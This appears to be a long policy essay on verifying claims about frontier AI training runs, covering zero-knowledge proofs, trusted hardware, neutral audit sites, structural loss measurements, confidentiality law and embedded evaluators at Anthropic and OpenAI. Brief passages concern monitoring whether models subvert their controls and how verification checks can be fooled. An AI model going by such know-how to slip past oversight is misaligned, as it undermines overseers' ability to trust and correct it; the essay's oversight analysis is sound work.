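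4. **Check.** If all four equations hold, the sum is zero for every r. If the developer had filed u = 18, the sum would be r³. A sum with any non-zero difference is zero for at most three values of r, so with two billion possible values, a false step has less than one chance in 600 million of passing.

Real systems use more efficient versions of this idea. A training step for a language model needs billions of equations, and a full proof has to cover every step. Kaizen, a system from 2024, folds the proof of each step into the next, so the final proof doesn't get longer as training continues, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. The total work of producing the proof still grows with every step.

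The proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would show an auditor only hashes, budgets and whether the training satisfied the agreed policy. The training examples, gradients and optimiser's state stay hidden.

### The largest models so far

The largest models for which researchers have proved a training step have 13 billion parameters, but the step is a limited kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The system, VeriLoRA, reportedly takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

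*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a higher overhead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a proof took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text, about 5,000 times as long as the ordinary step, and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, about 11,000 times as long. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a proof with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

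Proving the example run's pretraining would take more than 200 years on its 16,384 chips if the proof required 5,000 times the original computation. Even this estimate assumes that the overhead would be no higher when every weight changes.

Proofs of training that updates the whole network exist only for much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen took 882 seconds per update for an image network of about the same size. Repeating the training took much less time for a comparable task, about 6 seconds in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), but whoever repeats it has to see the data and the model.

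A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving a fact about one checkpoint instead of proving the training that produced it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test text, then proves the checkpoint's loss on that text. The estimated proving time for 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second.

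This method would suit a shared test of pretraining loss, because the developer could not tune the checkpoint to the text and the tester would never see the weights. But the proving times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on artificial numbers, not measurements of a complete proof. The method also can't show how the developer obtained the checkpoint.

### A proposal for frontier pretraining

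*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for frontier runs that requires less computation. Ordinary chips do the training, and the developer files hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it from saved weights and proves that randomly chosen results are correct. The proof system checks the chips' floating-point arithmetic, while earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation of it.

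The design has three kinds of proof:

- **An initial proof.** Before training starts, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full step on them and proves that it used the committed code, data and starting weights.
- **In-training proofs.** The auditor picks a step and a part of the network, then checks random entries there. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.
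- **Policy proofs.** The developer files a limit in advance, such as a maximum for training compute. Each proof carries a running total, and no valid proof can take the total past the limit.

A developer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor would attach a device to the cables between machines and hash the traffic independently.

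Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, although their detailed figures range from about 2% to 10%. That range would add $250,000 to $1.25 million to the example run's $12.5 million of chip time.

Most of this overhead comes from making the chips repeat their calculations exactly. The researchers measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The other figures are projections, and nobody has built the whole system. Large runs often split each layer across several chips, and in the researchers' tests, existing methods for making the communication between those chips repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64% or 89%.

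By their estimate, the audit would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. That would pay for roughly 10,600 challenges, but 10,000 of them would each cover a single operation. If 100 of the example run's million steps were false, 10,000 random challenges would have only a 63% chance of landing on at least one of them, and even then might test the wrong operation within that step. Sampling keeps the cost low, but it means the audit can miss a small change, just as re-execution can.

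The researchers list thirteen open problems:

- **Proofs:** a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix multiplication; a cheaper check of each multiplication; and a proof of a full gradient calculation for a language model with at least a million parameters
- **Repeatable computation:** a repeatable version of attention that costs less than 5% extra; and exact descriptions of how different chips round
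- **Independent evidence:** an open design for a sufficiently fast network device; a way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a way to observe traffic inside a machine; and a test that separates random hardware errors from tampering
- **Wider coverage:** mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several sites; and software that converts ordinary training code into the specification the proofs need

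The protocol's designers consider the gradient proof the riskiest part, since a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. *zkDL* proved gradient calculations for 10 million parameters, which makes success more plausible, but it did not use the floating-point arithmetic that this protocol requires.

The design's gaps in coverage matter just as much to a regulator. The design would cover the example run's pretraining but not its reinforcement learning, and it would not cover mixture-of-experts models, which many frontier developers now use. The 36-month estimate is therefore for a system that would still leave out much of frontier training.

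### Trusted hardware and signed records

Trusted hardware avoids the cost of a mathematical proof by relying on a chip that its owner can't secretly control. The process is called attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip hashes the program before running it.
3. It runs the program in memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter.
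4. It signs a statement containing hashes of the program, inputs and outputs.

The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of an approved program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes the certificate as attesting that this program produced this output from this input. As with re-execution, somebody still has to read the program. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements.

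Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that combines attestation with re-execution. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, and trusted hardware later repeats a random sample of the work. The system made training take 11% to 36% longer. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, which would be a serious burden in a long pretraining run.

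A large run also needs protection for the traffic between chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find that Nvidia's current security features lack the interface and the speed to record all the traffic inside a machine.

Signed training records are easier to produce. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that automatically creates a signed record for each job. The record contains hashes of the dataset, starting model, finished model, results and logs, as well as the training settings and software details. An auditor who later receives one of the hashed files can hash it again to check whether it has changed.

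The platform's tests ran on a machine with one consumer graphics card and used small image and table-based tasks. Creating a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

AIBoMGen leaves trusted hardware to future work, so users have to trust the platform's operator, who holds the signing key. The platform also accepts only approved training procedures, because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. A frontier developer writes its own training software, so it could not use the platform in its present form. The record also would not reveal harmful data in a correctly formatted dataset.

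If independently controlled software signed the loss, rollbacks and checkpoint hashes in a training-run report as they occurred, a developer could not edit the log undetected before an audit. The software would only have to record these values, so it should add little overhead even to a large run.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and describes secure hardware that could verify a run's compute, data and number of parameters. It could also verify which evaluations the developer ran, when, and with what results. A structural measurement would fit naturally into that list.

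Estimates of the time needed differ. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. That leaves out much of the work of certification and installation across a cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include both in their estimate of six to ten years for custom chips, though they are proposing an alternative.

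### Neutral data centres

At a neutral data centre, the auditor can use ordinary re-execution, with its usual tolerance for rounding differences, without taking the files away. For the example run, a check of 300 segments could work as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the site and agree on the software, the tests and the results that may leave.
2. The developer files its commitments, and the auditor then chooses the segments.
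3. The developer sends the encrypted checkpoints, data and code. The checkpoints take up about 960 terabytes, which would take 21 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second.
4. The site disconnects from outside networks and confirms that the files match the commitments.
5. Its 1,000 chips repeat the segments in about eight days. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $375,000.
6. The auditor leaves with the agreed results, and both sides watch the staff erase the files.

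This method needs no new mathematics and can run any test that works on ordinary chips. The auditor can also investigate a surprising result on the spot, while a proof can establish only the claim its designers encoded. The developer bears more risk, though, because a corrupt employee or a hidden flaw in the equipment could expose the weights.

It is still undecided who would build the site. Scher and Thiergart, who mainly consider rival governments, call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that have to start early. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists or the US defence research agency DARPA could fund the research, and that companies could join pilot projects voluntarily.

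A domestic regulator has an easier problem. It could pay an independent operator, or require developers to share the cost, while keeping control of the inspections. A site with 1,000 chips could carry out more than 40 audits of this size in a year, so developers would not each need their own site. I would start with a domestic pilot, because it could use existing chips and would show how much information auditors need.

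### Checking one structural claim

Suppose the example developer reports, "This rule detected no stage boundary at these 100 checkpoints." The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, from step 501,000 to step 600,000. The rule compares each estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) with a line fitted to the previous 50, so the claim depends on 150 estimates, starting at step 451,000.

The developer has to establish four things:

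- The 150 checkpoints are the ones it committed to for those steps.
- The text, sampling settings, random seeds and detection rule are the ones it filed before training.
- Each estimate comes from running the agreed sampler on the right checkpoint.
- The rule finds no five estimates in a row outside its range.

Hashes can establish the first two, and the last requires only simple arithmetic. The estimates account for nearly all the work, at 2,000 sampling steps each, or 300,000 in total.

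Small errors in those estimates matter. At the earlier boundary, the expected value was 150 and the first of the five low estimates was 141. Raising that estimate to 144 would have broken the run of five. Because the sampler's multiplier is 30, the developer could do this by overstating the average sampled loss by only 0.1. Overstating one estimate in every five in this way could keep the boundary out of the report.

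A zero-knowledge proof would have to cover the gradient, random noise and weight change in every sampling step. It would take 5,000 to 11,000 times the original computation, or about 15 to 33 times as much chip time as pretraining. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computation, but a single false step could move the weights to a region with higher loss. Correctly computed steps after it would record misleading values until the sampler returned to the original region. The developer would also have to show that converting the weights to whole numbers had not changed the result.

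A claim about ordinary loss would take much less compute to prove. If the compute required in *zkLLMPoT* grew in proportion to model size, the developer could prove the loss on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens at all 150 checkpoints with about 42,000 chip-hours, or 0.7% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. A complete proof would take more compute than these benchmarks suggest.

Trusted hardware would have to attest that it loaded the committed weights, ran the approved sampler and applied the rule to all 150 results. The calculation takes about 0.3% of pretraining compute, not counting any slowdown from the security features. The model's weights take up 200 gigabytes and don't fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, so the attestation would have to cover several chips and the connections between them.

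The auditor would run the sampler itself at a neutral data centre. The 150 sets of weights take up 30 terabytes, and the work would take about 19 hours on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Only the estimates would have to leave the data centre, and at three digits each they would fit in 200 bytes, far too little to hold the model. The auditor could also repeat some estimates with new seeds to check whether the result depended on the developer's choice of seeds.

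All three checks start from the checkpoints the developer filed. To show that those checkpoints came from the reported training, the developer would still need training proofs or re-execution of the segments between them.

### When a correct number is misleading

A proof can be valid even when the calculation differs from what the reader expects. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's declared architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes because the provider did run the declared model. Similarly, Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can show which website supplied a weather report, but not whether the report is correct.

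In the structural claim, the developer could have set the rule's range at 60 above or below the expected value instead of 6. The rule would then have missed the earlier boundary, and a proof that it detected nothing would still be correct. Even with a sensible range, the LLC might not respond to the changes that matter in a model this large. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish, for policy, between verifying that a developer met a technical rule and establishing that the rule addresses the risk.

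Evidence about what the LLC estimates mean has to come from tests with a known answer. The formation of induction heads is the best-studied boundary, but in the example run it would probably happen between steps 170 and 330, before the first LLC estimate at step 1,000. The developer would need extra estimates from the early checkpoints to test its sampler on this boundary.

The developer could also copy the checkpoint at step 550,000, train the copy until it gained a new ability, and check whether the rule detected the change. Repeating this for 20 different abilities would give a rough detection rate. Planted changes may be easier to detect than those that arise during ordinary training, so the developer should describe how it planted them.

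If a capability score rose from 20% to 60% over the 100 checkpoints while the rule detected nothing, the developer's claim would be true, but a regulator would have good reason to ignore it.

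## Deciding what the public, regulators and auditors each see

The example developer can claim in one sentence that it detected no stage boundary at 100 checkpoints. The detection rule also needs the 50 checkpoints before those, so the claim depends on 150 estimates, which fit in 200 bytes. The weights of the 150 checkpoints take up 30 terabytes. Somebody has to decide which of the sentence, estimates and weights to give to the public, to a regulator and to an auditor, based on how much a competitor could learn from each one and whether the recipient could use it to check the claim.

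### What each item gives away

A compute total by itself reveals little beyond roughly what the company spent, but rivals can combine it with other figures. If the developer of the example run published its 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining in one document and its 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens in another, anyone could use C ≈ 6 × P × D to work out that the model has 10¹¹ parameters. If the developer also published the final loss, rivals could judge how efficiently it trains by comparing that loss with what their own methods reach using the same compute. A developer should therefore review its disclosures together, including those to customers and investors.

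A loss trend shows a company's competitive position. OpenAI's chart showed outsiders that the company's pretraining loss had barely improved for almost three years. Rivals would have found this much more useful in 2025, while it was still true, so publishing a trend some months late can make it less sensitive.

A detailed curve may also expose methods. The *K2-Horizon* flagship's loss jumped when the team changed the data mixture, so anyone with the curve could see when the change happened. Losses on fixed collections of text would reveal more, since a sudden fall in the loss on code suggests that the developer had just added code. If each value has a timestamp, a reader can also work out how fast the chips ran. Leaving out the timestamps and reporting 100 points instead of a million hides most of this, though a jump as large as the one in *K2-Horizon* would still be visible. A rival would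 know that the mixture had changed, but usually not what the new one contained.

Competitors can see from a list of rollbacks which problems the developer had and which remedies failed, and those lessons are expensive to learn. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are among the least revealing items, because one number per checkpoint means little outside the run it came from. Estimates for individual attention heads, however, would reveal the number of layers and heads.

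A transcript exposes nearly everything. Its last checkpoint is the product, and its data and code would help a competitor build the next one. A commitment to the transcript reveals only when the developer filed it, unless the developer hashes a public dataset without first adding a random number. A competitor can then hash the same dataset and see from the matching hashes that the developer used it.

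### Harms that developers predict and harms on record

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated reason for redacting parts of the assessment was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals could make the whole field more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

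According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

All of these are plausible predictions, and for transcripts they hardly need evidence, because anyone who steals a checkpoint has stolen the product. The case is much weaker for loss trends. Pachocki conceded that the figures would help rivals but published them anyway, and Anthropic followed within two weeks, so both companies evidently thought the disadvantage was tolerable.

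Harm from breaches of government agencies is better documented. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make money. An agency that held frontier checkpoints would be a far more attractive target than the SEC.

### What the law keeps confidential

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general later investigates. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies in its guide *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) that excessive redaction may make their disclosures less effective.

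The state also exempts some reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request documents from state agencies. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists as exempt critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees covered by the whistleblower rules. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

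Training records are not on the list. A developer that voluntarily sent the office a loss curve would have to rely on California's general protection for trade secrets. Including the curve in a summary of risk from internal use would be safer, because the specific exemption should cover it there.

The exemption has limits even for the listed reports. The attorney general and the office may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but they don't need the developer's consent. A federal agency that received a copy would handle requests for it under federal law, which exempts trade secrets but doesn't apply California's exemption. From 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. There are so few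 frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company had a particular incident.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules cover the technical documentation for general-purpose models. Authorities may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

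The duty to delete reduces the damage from a breach, but a regulator who deletes a checkpoint after one review can't examine it again when somebody invents a better test. If the developer has to keep its own copy, the regulator can test that copy later and use a filed hash to confirm that it is the same file.

Punishing a leak under confidentiality rules doesn't reverse it, so a regulator is better off holding hashes and findings than checkpoints, as long as an auditor can see the checkpoints elsewhere.

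### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who works inside the company can examine its records without taking copies away. The auditor can also test a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

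In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access so that they could assess training pipelines as well as finished models. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun with METR. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, on company hardware and in company offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

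OpenAI divided the evaluation work among four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's terms, under which evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what an assessment needs.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access relevant to training | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
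| METR, at Anthropic | risk assessments of the company's models and practices | nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk staff | no veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | whether models subvert their controls, and whether training rewards this | selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training | two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
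| METR, at OpenAI | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run | independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | the quality of alignment tests after pretraining | transcripts of model behaviour from earlier training and evaluation runs | editorial control, but no results about internal-only models |
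| Goodfire, at OpenAI | monitoring and debugging of training runs | the internal workings of models, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform | mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

METR's work at OpenAI covers a gap left by technical checks such as re-execution schemes and zero-knowledge proofs, which struggle with reinforcement learning. An evaluator with the checkpoints and recorded attempts can still study them. METR also chooses what to investigate within the agreed run.

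Goodfire's assignment is the closest to structural monitoring, and its findings could show whether the method is useful for frontier models. But the main readers of those findings are OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Rules on what evaluators can publish from conversations with employees could matter as much as access to files. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the example developer told an evaluator that the team had widened the range of its LLC rule after two false alarms. Under such terms, the evaluator would need the company's confirmation or a dated copy of the old rule to publish this. If the company refused to confirm it,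 the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce does not consider its own access comparable to an employee's, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

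Auditor independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed those ties and the research centre it shares with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

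These objections are fair, but they are stronger reasons not to rely on METR alone than to deny it access. Money is a smaller concern than usual, since METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic and Transluce took none either. But Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators instead.

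Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than showing them only to management, because the committee oversees management. But its members still belong to the organisation under review, and a regulator does not automatically get a copy.

### What METR's assessment of Anthropic lost

On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of this work took place before the October announcement of employee-like access.

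METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. When METR worked from scores on Anthropic's capability index, its best estimate was a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

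Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain.

The uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, a year would bring almost 16 months of past progress, and at three times the rate it would bring three years. A regulator who reviewed models annually might accept the slower rate but not the faster one, and could not use the redacted evidence to narrow the range.

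Outsiders also can't test METR's explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Checking the first claim would require Anthropic's training compute over time, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. A company could publish each value divided by the first, which would show the growth rate but not the amounts.

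The assessment still has value. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Readers had to take less on trust in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because METR could state that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

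Anthropic's earlier risk report shows how a private version can differ from the public one. In the public version, released in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

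The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered more than anything the sentence included to a reader judging whether Anthropic was close to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

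This is a documented harm of secrecy, and the public knows about it only because an outsider read the private version. Auditors should routinely compare the private and public versions. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. Readers who can't see the redacted text then at least learn whether an independent reviewer thinks the redactions are justified.

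### Would more disclosure help?

For the example run, disclosure costs roughly $935,000: about $310,000 to store the training record for a year, $250,000 for a thousand of the lighter LLC estimates, and $375,000 to re-run 300 segments. That is 7.5% of the chip-time cost of pretraining, and it excludes pay for the staff who prepare the report. The expense would be noticeable for a smaller company with a single large run, but hardly so for one that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

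Readers may also ignore the result, or learn nothing from it. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models says the training data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers, but readers can do little with that information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on openness, scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data. Headlines also lose detail. AP (2026) summarised METR's November finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

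Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain why disclosure rules often disappoint. They study rules about training data, such as California's AB 2013, and identify three gaps:

- **The specification gap** lies between a rule's goal and the information needed to reach it.
- **The enforcement gap** lies between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that they do so accurately.
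- **The impact gap** lies between disclosure and any change in what companies do or what the public understands.

The enforcement gap is most serious for training records. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can tell from a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data. A model can also memorise a text without repeating it. An auditor can test whether a model was trained on the data a developer hands over, but showing that the developer handed over everything is much harder. The same applies to a list of rollbacks or training runs.

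This argument is a strong reason not to rely only on publishing detailed records. If the example developer put a million loss values on its website, the public could not compare them with the checkpoints, and in most cases no American state could punish the developer for altering them. The developer would give rivals useful information without making its own claims any easier to check.

A private record that no outsider examines is just as unenforceable, however, and fewer people can notice inconsistencies in it. Shen and colleagues see two ways forward, either requiring companies to disclose more or developing methods that can verify claims with less revealing disclosures. Training-run reports suit the second approach better than many data disclosures do, because an auditor can repeat a segment of training to check a report but can't check a claim about consent that way.

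Current oversight doesn't link checking to punishment. METR can examine Anthropic's records but can't fine the company. California can fine it for certain false statements, but has no routine way to learn that a training figure is false. A law could create that link by requiring auditors to send regulators their complete findings, while the public gets a redacted copy. Companies would object that this puts more secrets in government files. The objection has some merit, but findings reveal far less than transcripts, and a regulator who sees only the redacted copy is little better informed than the public.

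A regulator who wants to know whether a training run crossed a compute threshold needs an itemised total of the compute used, and a loss curve would not help. If nobody plans to act on an item, the developer should leave it out of reports and keep it in the transcript, where an auditor can find it.

### A model report for the example run

In the report below, the public sees the results, the regulator sees enough detail to notice omissions, and the auditor sees the underlying records. The auditor inspects the most sensitive files at a neutral data centre and takes away only the findings. The regulator receives those findings in full and can order a further check.

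The developer files the compute notice and the first commitments before training, then adds commitments and amendments as the run proceeds. It publishes the public version when it releases the model or starts using it internally on a large scale, whichever comes first. Any redaction needs a line stating the kind of information removed, the reason, and whether the auditor has seen the removed information. The auditor adds a sentence on whether the redaction changes what a reader would conclude.

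The loss figures are invented, like the rest of the run. At 4.2 bytes per token, a loss of 1.75 nats per token is 0.60 bits per byte.

| Item | Public version | Regulator's version | Auditor's version | How the auditor checks it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a list of the stages included | pretraining, 9.0 × 10²⁴; RL attempts, 0.6 × 10²⁴; RL training, 0.9 × 10²⁴; abandoned branches, 0.36 × 10²⁴ (not in the total); chips, duration and utilisation | the company's compute ledger, chip performance counters and cloud bills | compares the count with the hardware records, which should show about 7.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, including abandoned branches | training on chips that the company never declared |
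| Loss | 0.60 bits per byte after pretraining, on a shared test | 1.75 nats per token at 4.2 bytes per token; losses on several fixed collections of text every 10,000 steps, with changes in the training data marked | every logged value, including abandoned branches, and the committed checkpoints | measures the loss of randomly chosen checkpoints on its own text | abilities that the model gained in RL |
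| Structural measurement (LLC) | one stage boundary, 35% of the way through pretraining; follow-up tests found no new dangerous ability | settings, detection rule, all 996 usable estimates, the 4 failures and the action taken | weights from both sides of the boundary | repeats estimates with new seeds and confirms that the developer filed the rule before step 0 | whether the LLC responds to dangerous changes in a model this large |
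| Incidents during the run | 40 rollbacks; no detected attempt by the model to evade its controls | date, step, suspected cause and response for each rollback; every alert that led to an investigation | original logs, monitoring records and private interviews with engineers | matches the rollbacks with the ledger, where 40,000 abandoned steps should take about 250,000 chip-hours | behaviour that no monitor recorded and no employee mentioned |
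| Transcript commitments | one 32-byte hash and its filing date | a hash for each block of 100 checkpoints, with dated amendments for changes to the plan | checkpoints, data and code for about 300 segments | re-runs the segments and compares the results within a tolerance set in advance | the RL stage; small falsifications, since the random draw would miss ten false segments 74% of the time |
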